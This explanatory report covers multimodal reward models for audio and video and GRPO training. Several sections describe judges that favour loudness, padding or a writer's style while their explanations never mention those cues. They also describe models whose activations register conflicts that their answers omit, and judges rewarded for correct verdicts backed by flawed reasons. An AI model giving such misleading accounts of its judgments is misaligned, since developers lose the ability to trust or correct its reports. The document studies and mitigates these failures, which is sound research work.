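The judges and listeners agreed more about sad voices than about happy ones. Both preferred neutral voices to sad ones, though the listeners' preference was stronger. Listeners also leaned towards neutral voices over happy ones, whereas three of the five judges significantly favoured happy ones.

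Some of these irrelevant differences affected judgments more when the models compared clips directly than when they scored them separately. SQ-LLM gave the louder and original clips identical scores separately, but chose the louder one in 59.1% of direct comparisons. Adding a second of silence to each end of a clip hardly changed UniSRM's separate scores, but it chose the padded clip in only 6.9% of direct comparisons.

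The judges' written explanations rarely revealed the shortcut. In the loudness test, UniSRM's explanations never used the words "loud" or "volume", and fewer than 1% mentioned the sound level in any other way. All of them used general terms such as naturalness, prosody or quality, so a developer who read only the explanations would be unlikely to notice that volume had affected the verdict.

### Predicting the preferred answer without the clip

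The EmoPrefer dataset gives a judge a video with sound and two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in it, and the judge predicts which description a human annotator preferred. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, tested how well a simple statistical model could make this prediction without the video, the sound or the words of the descriptions. Its 18 input features were four measures of length and 14 indicators identifying which of seven AI models had written each description.

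The table compares it with judges built on seven-billion-parameter models. The scores are weighted F1, which is similar to accuracy, and guessing gets roughly 50. The last column covers pairs where the annotator preferred the description from the model that usually loses in the training data.

| Predictor | All pairs (1,625) | Similar length (310) | Usual loser won (552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 features, no content | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
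| Fine-tuned judge, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned judge, 12 frames and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, not fine-tuned | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

The 18 features did about as well as the fine-tuned judges, even on descriptions of similar length. Most of the features' predictive power came from which model wrote each description. The writer's identity alone scored 65.5, while length alone scored 56.1. Every pair compared descriptions from two different models, and the seven models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%.

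The judges didn't receive the models' names, but a classifier that used only words and two-word phrases could identify the model from its writing 99.5% of the time. A judge can therefore learn to favour one model's style without checking that model's claims against the video.

The last column is better evidence that the judges did this than their equal scores are, since two predictors can reach the same total by getting different pairs right. On the pairs in that column, the text-only judge sided with the usual winner 80% of the time, and the judge with frames and sound 73%. Having the clip helped a little there, but produced no detectable gain across all pairs or on those of similar length.

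Some of the low scores in the last column may come from wrong labels. Each label comes from a single annotator, and if that annotator mistakenly chooses the weaker model's description, the pair is likely to end up in this group. The usual winner may also win because its descriptions are more accurate. In that case, favouring it is a sensible guess, but the judge still hasn't checked the particular description.

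Benchmarks for generated video have a similar weakness. *IsoVRBench* reports that in three such benchmarks, 74% to 78% of the human labels can be predicted just from knowing which two generators are being compared. On VideoGen-RewardBench, this method is 77.4% accurate, about the same as the best of nine reward models at 77.5%. On GenAI-Bench, the best reward model is 80.8% accurate and this method 74.1%, so the model is probably using something beyond how each generator usually ranks.

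A benchmark score is generally weak evidence that a judge uses the clip unless researchers also report how well a predictor can score without it. Training gains need the same check. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* describes video models that improved after reinforcement learning even when they received no frames, and recommends reporting results with no frames and with shuffled frames.

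This criticism is weaker where both clips come from the same generator, as in the hard pairs of *VA-Judger* and the shuffled pairs of *IsoVRBench*. It is also weaker for VURB's length-matched pairs of right and wrong responses, although recognising the writer might still help a judge there. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusions to the data and judges they tested. A stronger judge might find evidence in the EmoPrefer videos that these judges missed.

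### When sound, picture and text conflict

Sound and picture usually support the same answer, so a model can often answer a question about one by using the other. To expose this, two studies made the sound and picture conflict. They tested general omni-modal models rather than reward models, but the results are relevant because SpeechJudge, UniSRM and SQ-LLM all build on Qwen2.5-Omni, which both studies tested.

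Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, took pairs of samples with the same question but different answers. For example, the question might be whether there is a cello sound, with a cello playing in one sample and a trumpet in the other. They combined each picture with each sound to make four versions, then measured how much swapping the picture or the sound changed the model's relative preference for the two answers. Their Shortcut Index is

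Shortcut Index = |picture effect| / (|picture effect| + |sound effect|)

For questions about sound, the index should be 0. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 0.48 and MiniCPM-o 2.6 scored 0.55, so the picture affected their answers about as much as the sound did. HumanOmniV2, a version of Qwen2.5-Omni trained further with supervised fine-tuning and GRPO, scored 0.50.

Ma and Lin then tried six variants of reinforcement learning with GRPO, each for 1,000 steps. All six rewarded correct answers and proper formatting, and four added a reward based on how the model described the input. The table shows the change in the Shortcut Index, where negative numbers are improvements.

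| Variant | Change in index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Graded score for the description | +0.019 | +0.005 to +0.033 |
| How much the description helps another model answer | −0.002 | −0.018 to +0.015 |
| Whether another model can answer from the description, combined with the model's own correctness | +0.005 | −0.010 to +0.020 |
| Yes/no verdict on the description | inconclusive | – |
| No added reward | +0.003 | −0.011 to +0.016 |
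| No added reward, with swapped clips in the training data | −0.021 | −0.036 to −0.007 |

None of the six removed the shortcut. A reward for correct answers is the same whether the model used the sound or the picture. Rewarding descriptions can increase the picture's influence. This happened with the judge that gave graded scores, which awarded the visual score about three times as often as the audio score.

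A different way of training on swapped clips worked much better. Ma and Lin gave the model all four combinations, labelled each by its sound or its picture, depending on the question, and trained the model directly to prefer the right answer over the wrong one. On new questions about sound, the index fell by 59.9%, from 0.56 to 0.22. When sound and picture conflicted, the model's written answers followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. Further GRPO training did not undo the improvement.

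In *Senses Wide Shut*, Nguyen, Gao and colleagues (2026) put a false detail in the question and left the clip unaltered. They used 500 film clips lasting one to five minutes. In one, a man wears a maroon shirt, but the question refers to his blue shirt while asking about something else. The multiple-choice options let the model report that a visual or audio detail in the question was wrong.

Seven of the eight open models caught at most 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false audio details. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 94.0% of the visual ones and 48.6% of the audio ones, but it answered only about half of the ordinary questions correctly because it often also rejected true details. The remaining open model, Qwen3-Omni, had a similar problem.

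Nguyen and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each open model's activations to test whether the model represented the conflict internally. For false visual details, the classifier was 83% to 86% accurate on six of the seven models that rarely reported such details. A classifier that used only the text of the question reached 73.4%, so part of the accuracy came from the wording. After the researchers removed what the text could predict, accuracy was still 77% to 81%.

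The evidence for audio is much weaker. After the same correction, accuracy on those six models was 66% to 70%, below the text classifier's 71.4%. There were also two ordinary questions for every one with a false detail, so always answering "no false detail" would be right 67% of the time.

Nguyen and colleagues then used a classifier's output to raise the probability of the options that report an error. Average accuracy across ordinary and misleading questions rose by 15.0 points, or by 9.9 points when they limited the loss on ordinary questions to 3 points. Most of the models improved partly by rejecting more questions overall. Even so, the result suggests that the models' activations held usable information about the conflict that their answers didn't reflect. A reward model with the same problem could favour an answer that mentions a blue shirt even though the model's activations register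 the mismatch. Neither study tested this.

### Shortcuts on close pairs

Like position bias, a shortcut probably changes more verdicts when the candidates are close in quality, though none of these studies measures this directly. If the clips Huo and colleagues compared were otherwise equally good, the preference they found for wordier clips corresponds to a bonus of about 0.88 on the Bradley–Terry scale. That bonus would change about 2 verdicts in 100 when the less wordy clip is better by 4 on that scale, but about 21 in 100 when it is better by only 0.2, and in the second case the judge would usually choose the worse clip.

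This calculation assumes the bonus is the same size on both pairs. A judge might instead rely on wordiness mainly when it detects no other difference, and the shortcut would then matter even less on easy pairs.

*IsoVRBench* provides the closest experimental evidence. It varied the size of a real difference in quality by using 8 or 16 generation steps instead of the usual 50 to make degraded clips, with the prompt and random seed fixed. Eight of the nine reward models were 7.4 to 14.2 points more accurate on the 8-step clips, which lost more quality, than on the 16-step clips. Smaller differences were therefore harder for these models to judge, but the experiment doesn't show whether shortcuts caused the extra errors. Researchers could test that by adding the same shortcut, such as extra volume, to the worse candidate in both easy and close pairs and comparing how many verdicts change.

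## How group relative policy optimisation trains a judge on pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a judge the wording and layout of good judgments, but it never tests the judge's own verdicts. *VA-Judger* points out that a judge trained this way may score one clip higher on its criteria and then name the other as the winner. Given the clip of the woman leaving the room, such a judge might write that the window closes while the lamp is still on, whatever the frames show, because its training examples often contained similar sentences.

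Reinforcement learning instead trains on judgments that the model writes itself. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a seven-billion-parameter language model to solve mathematics problems. It adapts an older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs a second network of about the same size to predict each output's reward, and reinforces outputs that score higher than predicted. GRPO drops this network and compares each output's reward with the average for several outputs to the same question. With 64 outputs per question, it raised the model's accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 46.8% to 51.7%.

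### One training step

For a judge, one GRPO step on a preference pair goes as follows:

1. The judge receives the clip, the question and both answers, and writes k separate judgments, also called rollouts. Random sampling makes them differ.
2. A program extracts the verdict from each judgment and compares it with the label. In the simplest version, a match earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0.
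3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is that judgment's advantage.
4. An update makes the tokens of judgments with positive advantages more likely, and the tokens of judgments with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose that three of eight judgments choose the correct answer about the window and the lamp. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625) ≈ 0.484. The advantages are then:

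Correct verdict: (1 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ +1.29

Wrong verdict: (0 − 0.375) / 0.484 ≈ −0.77

The three positive advantages and the five negative ones add up to zero. Every token in a judgment gets the same advantage, so when a judgment describes the clip correctly but names the wrong winner, training makes the correct description less likely too. Training can separate the useful sentences from the harmful ones only over many groups.

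The update also has two brakes. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Training maximises the average over all tokens of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·D

where A is the advantage and the clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that had a probability of 50% earns nothing more once a positive advantage has raised it to 60%, or once a negative one has lowered it to 40%. This limit matters only when a developer makes several updates from the same judgments, because ρ is exactly 1 at the first update.

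The second brake, D, measures how far the model has drifted from a fixed reference model, usually the judge before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* estimates it as q − log q − 1, where q is the token's probability under the reference model divided by its current probability. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and about 0.31 when training has halved the token's probability. The constant β sets the strength of this penalty, called the KL penalty after the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

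Wei and colleagues trained their generative video judge with the plain 1-or-0 reward, four judgments per pair, a clipping range of ε = 0.2 and a KL penalty weight of β = 0.001. *DeepSeekMath* used a much larger β, 0.04. *VA-Judger* uses neither clipping nor a KL penalty, and omitting the penalty saves the memory that a copy of the reference model would take up.

*DeepSeekMath* averages the loss over the tokens within each output, so each token in a 600-token wrong judgment gets half the penalty of a token in a 300-token one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that rambling can dilute the penalty for a wrong answer. A variant called Dr. GRPO removes both this averaging and the division by the standard deviation.

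Developers often run SFT before GRPO. Kong and colleagues explain that without SFT, the reinforcement learning updates go toward fixing the format of the judgments instead of improving verdicts on close pairs. The judge also has to produce some correct verdicts before GRPO can reinforce them.

### When a group teaches nothing

If all the judgments in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update. Xin (2026) notes in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* that the KL penalty still applies to these groups, so the model can move back towards the reference model without learning anything about the pair.

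With a binary reward, the chance of this follows from the judge's probability p of giving the correct verdict on that pair. All k verdicts are right with probability p^k and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k, so

P(all verdicts agree) = p^k + (1 − p)^k

| Chance of a correct verdict (p) | All four agree | All eight agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 13% | 0.8% |
| 0.55 | 13% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 25% | 6% |
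| 0.80 | 41% | 17% |
| 0.90 | 66% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 81% | 66% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a group of eight is also unanimous about 66% of the time when the judge is nearly always wrong (p = 0.05), as *Where Groups Split* (2026) calculates.

Close pairs can therefore supply most of the usable groups even when they are a minority of the data. Suppose each judgment has a 55% chance of being right on a close pair and a 95% chance on an easy one. With eight judgments per pair, 99% of the close pairs but only 34% of the easy ones produce a mixed group, with both right and wrong verdicts. At these rates, the hard pairs in Omni-Preference, where 28% of the pairs count as hard, would supply about 54% of the mixed groups.

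Mixed groups also differ in how much the judge learns from them. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, modelled GRPO with a simplified equation for how the probability p of a correct output changes. With accurate rewards, p changes at a rate proportional to (p(1 − p))^1.5, which is about 12 times as high at p = 0.55 as at p = 0.95.

Pairs can be useful even when the judge's accuracy on them, p, is well away from 50%. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups of eight are mixed when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and *Follow the Mixed Groups* (2026) puts the share at half or more when p is between about 0.08 and 0.92.

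The formula applies to one pair at a time, so using a judge's average accuracy in it can be badly misleading. Xin sampled about 25,000 groups of eight solutions to mathematics problems from a small language model. The model's average reward was 0.26, for which the formula predicts that 9% of groups will be unanimous, but about 65% were. Differences in difficulty between problems could explain this, since a model that always solves some problems and never solves the others produces only unanimous groups.

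A judge with 55% accuracy on close pairs may have a 55% chance of being right on each one, or it may always get the same 55% right and the rest wrong. In the first case, its eight verdicts on almost any pair will include both right and wrong ones, while in the second they never will. A judge that always picks the answer shown first is an example of the second case. Its eight verdicts on a pair all earn the same reward, so GRPO can't correct the bias. A pair helps training only if the judge's verdicts on it differ, which is more likely, but not certain, when the two answers are close in quality.

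### The cost of wrong labels

Suppose that a fraction e of the labels are wrong at random. A correct verdict then earns the reward with probability 1 − e, and a wrong verdict earns it with probability e. If the judge is right with probability p, its expected reward is

(1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

The first e is a constant, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean, leaving the signal multiplied by 1 − 2e. Gemini's agreement with people in *VA-Judger* suggests a label accuracy of 80% on easy pairs and 60% on hard ones, if the human choices are correct. At those accuracies, the signal would shrink to 0.6 of its full strength on easy pairs and 0.2 on hard ones.

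The factor is an average over many pairs. All judgments in a group share one label, so a wrong label reverses the sign of every advantage in the group. In the example with three correct verdicts out of eight, each correct verdict would get −1.29 and each wrong one +0.77. At 60% label accuracy, 60 of every 100 mixed groups push the judge in the right direction and the other 40 push it equally hard in the wrong direction. To average out these errors as well as with clean labels, a developer would need roughly 1/0.2² = 25 times as many pairs, compared with about three times as many at 80% accuracy.

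Label errors of this size can cancel the advantage of close pairs. Take 100 close pairs and 100 easy ones, with the judge's accuracy at 55% and 95% as before:

| | Mixed groups | Pushing the right way | Pushing the wrong way | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close pairs, 60% of labels correct | 99 | 59 | 40 | about 20 |
| Easy pairs, 80% of labels correct | 34 | 27 | 7 | about 20 |

The two sets aren't exactly equal, because the judge learns more from some mixed groups than from others and a count of groups doesn't measure this. But the count shows why a developer who trains on close pairs should first pay for better labels for those pairs.

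GRPO partly protects the judge from wrong labels on easy pairs, which produce the largest gradients under the Bradley–Terry loss. If a judge has a 95% chance of choosing the better answer, all eight of its judgments in a group agree on 66% of such pairs. When they agree and the label is wrong, all eight earn 0, so their advantages are zero and the error does no damage. In most of the remaining groups, one judgment disagrees with the other seven, and a wrong label gives that mistaken judgment an advantage of about +2.65.

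An AI model that grades each judgment separately can make independent errors, which are a different problem. In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) considers eight correct outputs and a grader that wrongly fails each one with a probability of 5%. In 34% of such groups, the grader creates a false contrast by giving different rewards to outputs that are all correct. If it fails just one of the eight, that output gets an advantage of −2.47. (Sakib uses the sample standard deviation, which makes advantages slightly smaller than in the examples above.) A wrong shared label can't create a false contrast, because it changes all eight rewards together.

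The results from 58 studies collected in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) fit this difference. In one study on programming tasks, reversing the rewards of whole groups up to 15% of the time left the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run. Reversing only 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

### What the calculation assumes

The factor 1 − 2e is correct only if the label errors are random. A label must be equally likely to be wrong whichever answer is better, and the errors must not follow any cue that the judge can learn. The error rate must also be the same for all the pairs in the calculation, but labels are least reliable on the closest pairs, where annotators resort to what *SoliReward* calls subjective tie-breaking.

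Gupta and Joshi give the general form of the factor as 1 minus the rate at which wrong outputs earn the reward minus the rate at which correct ones miss it. With two possible verdicts and one label, both rates equal e. In Rad and colleagues' model, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends if the factor is positive. At zero the trained model drifts, and below zero it gets worse. In their experiments with a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, learning also changed direction at zero.

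That model leaves out clipping and the KL penalty, and it assumes unlimited training, while real runs are finite. After the same amount of training, Rad and colleagues' noisy runs with a factor of 0.3 scored 14.6 and 16.0, against 20.8 with clean rewards.

Gupta and Joshi also report a test close to the case of 60% label accuracy. When researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a test set, compared with 75.9% after clean training. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed. The experiment used PPO rather than group relative policy optimisation. Judges may also tolerate less noise than the Qwen result suggests, because a reversed mathematics question rewards every wrong answer, and these are usually scattered over many values, while a reversed preference pair pushes the judge towards a single wrong verdict.

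Systematic errors are more dangerous because the judge can learn them. If a teacher model always prefers the wordier answer, and this makes 20% of the labels wrong, the formula gives a factor of 0.6 across the whole dataset. But the errors all fall on pairs where the shorter answer is better. On those pairs e is 1 and the factor is −1, so GRPO trains the judge to get them wrong, and more data from the same teacher reinforces the error.

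Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled experiment in which a grader accepted wrong answers to arithmetic problems whenever they contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A judge can't exploit wrong labels as freely, because it doesn't choose which pairs have them. Gupta and Joshi find that errors tied to particular inputs tend to reduce accuracy gradually or do limited harm.

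Wrong labels are especially easy to learn when they match a model's existing mistakes. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) labelled mathematics questions with the model's own wrong answers. The model already tended to give those answers, so it earned an average reward 149% higher than with correct labels, while its reasoning became shorter and less accurate. A video judge would face the same problem if its teacher shared its blind spots. If both overlook the order of events, for example, the teacher's wrong labels reward verdicts that the judge already favours.

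### Correct verdicts that are guesses

A judge that ignores the clip and picks an answer at random is right half the time, and each correct guess earns the same reward as a correct judgment reached carefully. In mathematics, a wrong method rarely leads to the right answer. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found, on text tasks, that mathematical solutions with correct answers almost always had sound reasoning, whereas the critiques behind correct preference verdicts were flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a seven-billion-parameter judge.

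On average, GRPO favours judgments that use the clip over guesses. Suppose that two of eight judgments use the order of events in the clip and are right, while the other six are guesses and three of them are right. Each of the five correct judgments gets an advantage of +0.77, and each of the three wrong ones gets −1.29. The guesses average −0.26, so over many groups the judgments that use the clip become more likely. In this group, however, three of the five judgments that training reinforces gave unsupported reasons.

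If the judge can't detect the event that decides a pair at all, every judgment is a guess, and training has no better judgment to reinforce. Training also can't favour careful reasoning over a shortcut that is right just as often, so a favourite phrase or a preference for long answers can become more common without lowering measured accuracy.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, measured whether training makes a judge more likely to reach correct verdicts with inadequate explanations. They used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether a text judge's explanation named the reasons that mattered in a reference judgment. A 14-billion-parameter judge rewarded only for its verdicts became slightly more accurate on one benchmark, from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with an inadequate explanation rose from 40.0% to 46.9%. In an eight-billion-parameter judge, that share fell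 slightly on the same benchmark, from 45.8% to 44.6%, so the harm isn't inevitable. These runs used PPO, but the simplest form of GRPO uses the same verdict-only reward.

### When small differences in form become large advantages

Many developers reward more than the verdict. Kong and colleagues, for example, also reward valid formatting and substantive explanations. When all the responses in a group give the same verdict, their rewards differ only through these extra terms, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies those differences.

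If eight judgments all reach the correct verdict and earn 1 point each, but only seven earn a 0.01 bonus for including every heading, the standard deviation of the rewards is about 0.0033. The judgment without the bonus gets an advantage of about −2.65, and the others get about +0.38. These are the same advantages as if seven verdicts had been right and one wrong, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the bonus. Making the bonus smaller therefore changes almost nothing until it approaches the tiny constant that software adds to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.

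Easy pairs provide the least training signal about the clip because their groups are often unanimous, and a unanimous group trains the judge only on its use of headings. This would happen in two-thirds of groups of eight at 95% accuracy, compared with only 1% at 55% accuracy.

*Learning When to Think* (2026) calls this the "normalization-amplification problem". In that paper, a small reward discount for longer reasoning became a strong push towards shorter reasoning when every answer in a group was correct. The paper fixes this by subtracting the mean and skipping the division, so small differences stay small. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that the same change improved results when rewards were noisy and close together, but had little effect when they were sparse and reliable.

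Dividing by the standard deviation does little harm when every reward is 1 or 0. In a mixed group of eight, the standard deviation is always between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51, as *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) calculates. *What Broke & Why* objects that the division gives most weight to nearly unanimous groups, and in a seven-to-one split the output with the different reward does get an unusually large advantage. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* also shows that the amplification can be far greater with fractional rewards. For example, if 40 people vote on an output, one person's vote can count as much as all 40.

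Skipping the division by the group's standard deviation can also cause problems. *GDPO* (2026) trained small language models to call software tools, with separate rewards for correctness and format. Ordinary GRPO produced the correct format 76% of the time, and GRPO without the division never did. Normalising each reward separately before adding them raised the figure to 81%. This lets each reward influence training, but a group whose verdicts all match still trains only the format.

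### Remedies

Rewarding the judge's reasons as well as its verdict can discourage guessing. *VA-Judger* gives partial credit when the judge's scores on individual criteria match the reasons that annotators selected. Wang and colleagues add a bonus when the verdict is right and the critique resembles a human one. Lai and colleagues give no reward unless both the verdict and the explanation pass. With this reward, their 14-billion-parameter judge gave inadequate explanations for 29.2% of its correct verdicts, down from 46.9% with the verdict-only reward, and its accuracy was 0.8 points higher.

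These rewards depend on a reliable check of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues tested several checking methods on 49 critiques. GPT-5-mini was right 49% of the time when it assessed the critiques directly and 86% of the time when it compared their main points with those in a human critique. This small sample suggests that a checker needs a human reference. Even with one, its mistakes affect individual judgments and can create the false contrasts that Sakib describes. If a checker wrongly fails 10% of sound explanations, 57% of groups with eight sound explanations will contain at least one such error.

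Judging each pair with the answers in both orders reduces the reward a judge can get from guessing or position bias. If a developer rewards the judge only when it is right in both orders, independent guesses are rewarded 25% of the time instead of 50%, and a judge that always picks the first answer is never rewarded. Each reward then requires a second judgment. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses answer order before GRPO, by training a judge of text and images to prefer judgments that don't change with order, length or formatting.

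GRPO training then rewards the judge when its pointwise and pairwise verdicts on the same answers agree. On the paper's own benchmark, the verdicts agreed 65.5% of the time, compared with 60.6% for the starting model. Rewarding consistency alone would also reinforce consistently wrong verdicts, so it can't replace labels.

Filtering by difficulty avoids wasting computation on unanimous groups. The GRPO variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect output. For a judge, difficulty has to be measured from the judge's own verdicts, because a question can be hard to answer even when two answers to it are easy to compare. Wei and colleagues instead removed questions that the answering models always got right or always got wrong.

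The filter removes many mislabelled easy pairs, because a good judge's verdicts on them all count as wrong. It also removes pairs that the judge consistently gets wrong, and training on those may improve it most. On most of the remaining pairs the judge's verdicts are mixed, so a wrong label nearly always pushes the judge in the wrong direction. A developer who filters this way therefore needs more accurate labels than one who trains on every pair.

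## Reinforcement learning compared with other ways of training a judge

When a judge improves after GRPO, the cause may be the reinforcement learning, the preference pairs it trained on, or the reasoning it learned to write before its verdict. To separate these causes, researchers need to compare judges that differ in only one respect, but most published comparisons change several things at once.

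### The same pairs, two training methods

Wei and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison. They trained VideoDRM, a discriminative judge, with the Bradley–Terry loss, and VideoGRM, a generative judge, with GRPO. Both started from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and used the same learning rate, frame sampling and 245,000 pairs of text answers, 35,000 about videos and 210,000 about images.

VideoDRM and VideoGRM also differed in other ways. VideoDRM was trained with three passes through the data and VideoGRM with one. VideoDRM scores each answer separately, while VideoGRM takes both answers together and writes out its reasoning. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

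| Test | Starting model | VideoDRM | VideoGRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VURB: general questions | 51.3 | 65.6 | 54.7 |
| VURB: reasoning | 51.0 | 62.8 | 62.0 |
| VURB: long videos | 57.1 | 62.2 | 61.8 |
| **VURB: overall** | 52.4 | 63.8 | 59.3 |
| VideoRewardBench: short-answer perception | – | 56.2 | 54.1 |
| VideoRewardBench: reasoning | – | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| VideoRewardBench: safety | – | 80.3 | 73.5 |
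| **VideoRewardBench: overall** | – | 64.7 | 64.6 |

VideoDRM's lead on VURB comes almost entirely from the general questions, where it is 10.9 points ahead. On the other two groups, the judges are less than a point apart. They drew on VideoRewardBench because VideoDRM's better results on safety were offset by VideoGRM's better results on reasoning, knowledge and long descriptions. Without the safety pairs, VideoGRM leads by 61.5% to 60.1%, calculated from the category scores.

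VURB's voting rule may explain part of the split result, because it counts tied votes as wrong and, of the two judges, only VideoGRM can tie. If ties earned half credit, a 9% tie rate for VideoGRM would be enough to close the 4.5-point gap, but Wei and colleagues don't report how often it tied. The usual VideoRewardBench test takes a single verdict, so it has no penalty for ties. But the rule applies to all of VURB, so it doesn't explain why the gap is confined to general questions. The rule can also make VideoDRM's improvement over the starting model look larger, because the starting model can lose points for ties too.

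VideoGRM may also have had too little training. When Wei and colleagues trained on the 35,000 video pairs alone, the Bradley–Terry judge reached 62.5% on VURB and the GRPO judge only 54.0%, 1.6 points above the starting model. Adding the image pairs raised the Bradley–Terry judge's score by 1.3 points and the GRPO judge's by 5.3. With only four judgments per pair, all four often agree, and the judge then learns nothing about the verdict from that pair. More passes through the data might therefore narrow the gap, but they might not help with the general questions, where adding the image pairs left VideoGRM's score almost unchanged (54.8% before, 54.7% after).

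A third possibility is that VideoDRM learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. Two models wrote all the answers in the video training pairs, and the same two are among the five that wrote VURB's answers. If one of them is right more often, a judge can score higher by favouring its style. Testing a predictor that used only the writer's identity would show how much this could raise a judge's score on VURB.

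GRPO reduced position bias, although the reward had no term for the order of the answers. With eight votes, the gap between first-place and second-place verdicts fell from 31.8 points in the starting model to 22.2 in VideoGRM. With two votes, it fell from 37.4 to 23.4. Some of the drop probably reflects more repeatable verdicts rather than less bias.

GRPO on the video pairs alone also improved the model's own answers. Its accuracy on Video-Holmes, a set of questions about videos, improved by 6.6%, although the same pairs had barely improved it as a judge on VURB.

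### When the base model and the data differ too

Jin and colleagues also trained one judge with each method, but the two judges differ in almost every other way. Their Bradley–Terry judge started from MiniCPM-o 2.6, an omni-modal model, and was trained on 317,000 pairs. Their GRPO judge started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which doesn't accept audio, and was trained on 10,000 pairs. The table gives each judge's accuracy in per cent on their benchmark, excluding ties.

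| Task | MiniCPM-o 2.6 | Bradley–Terry judge | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | GRPO judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text answers about video | 71.6 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 75.5 |
| Generated video | 61.2 | 72.8 | 64.6 | 62.0 |
| Average of the seven tasks without audio | 62.1 | 74.5 | 67.4 | 69.7 |

The Bradley–Terry judge gained 12.3 points over its base model across the seven tasks, and the GRPO judge gained 2.3. The GRPO judge scored below its base model on both video tasks, though those drops could be due to chance because each task has fewer than 500 pairs. The Bradley–Terry judge was trained on 32 times as much data, which might well explain its larger gain. Jin and colleagues didn't train a Bradley–Terry judge on the smaller set.

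The comparison becomes less fair when ties count. The Bradley–Terry judge predicts a tie when its two scores are close enough, and Jin and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest accuracy on the test itself. The generative judges had no such adjustment.

The Bradley–Terry judge also improved on audio, although its training data contained no audio pairs. Its accuracy rose from 69.8% to 75.5% on text answers about sound, and from 54.8% to 66.4% on generated sound. Some of what it learned from text, images and generated video must carry over to audio. With ties included, a version trained only on text pairs improved from 60.5% to 69.8% on text answers about sound, close to the 70.6% reached with the full data.

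Jin and colleagues' judge improved on sound without reinforcement learning or speech data. So if a developer trains a speech judge with GRPO on speech pairs and compares it only with the untrained model, the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning, or even the speech data, caused the gain.

### Training on the pairs a model gets wrong

A before-and-after comparison within one training run at least keeps the base model fixed. *Unified Multimodal Chain-of-Thought Reward Model through Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives results for each stage of training UnifiedReward-Think. The base model is UnifiedReward, an existing judge of images and video that writes little or no reasoning.

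The researchers first trained the judge with SFT on 5,000 image comparisons with reasoning written by GPT-4o. The judge then wrote judgments on a much larger set of image and video pairs, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the judgments that reached the right verdict, a method called rejection sampling. They used the pairs it got wrong for GRPO, with eight judgments per pair and a reward for the right verdict and the right format.

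The table gives accuracy in per cent with ties left out of the two video tests. VL-RewardBench tests judges of text answers about images.

| Training | GenAI-Bench, video | VideoGen-RewardBench | VL-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward | 77.2 | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| + GPT-4o's reasoning | 75.3 | 76.8 | 66.9 |
| + its own correct judgments | 78.9 | 79.7 | 72.1 |
| + GRPO | 82.3 | 80.5 | 73.8 |
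| Finished judge, giving only a verdict | 81.6 | 79.9 | 73.1 |
| UnifiedReward + GRPO, never writing reasoning | 78.4 | 79.5 | 69.0 |

Imitating GPT-4o made the judge worse on all three tests. After rejection sampling, GRPO added 0.8 to 3.4 points. On VL-RewardBench, most of the improvement over UnifiedReward came before reinforcement learning began.

Once trained, the judge lost only 0.6 to 0.7 points when it gave a verdict without writing out its reasoning. Reasoning may still help during training, because the version that never wrote any gained much less from GRPO. However, that version also skipped both fine-tuning stages, which could also explain its smaller gain.

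The GRPO stage also used pairs that the fine-tuning stages had left out. Fine-tuning the judge on those pairs, with reasoning that led to the right verdict, would have shown whether GRPO was needed. UnifiedReward-Think also scored slightly below its base model on VideoRewardBench, so the gains don't extend to every task.

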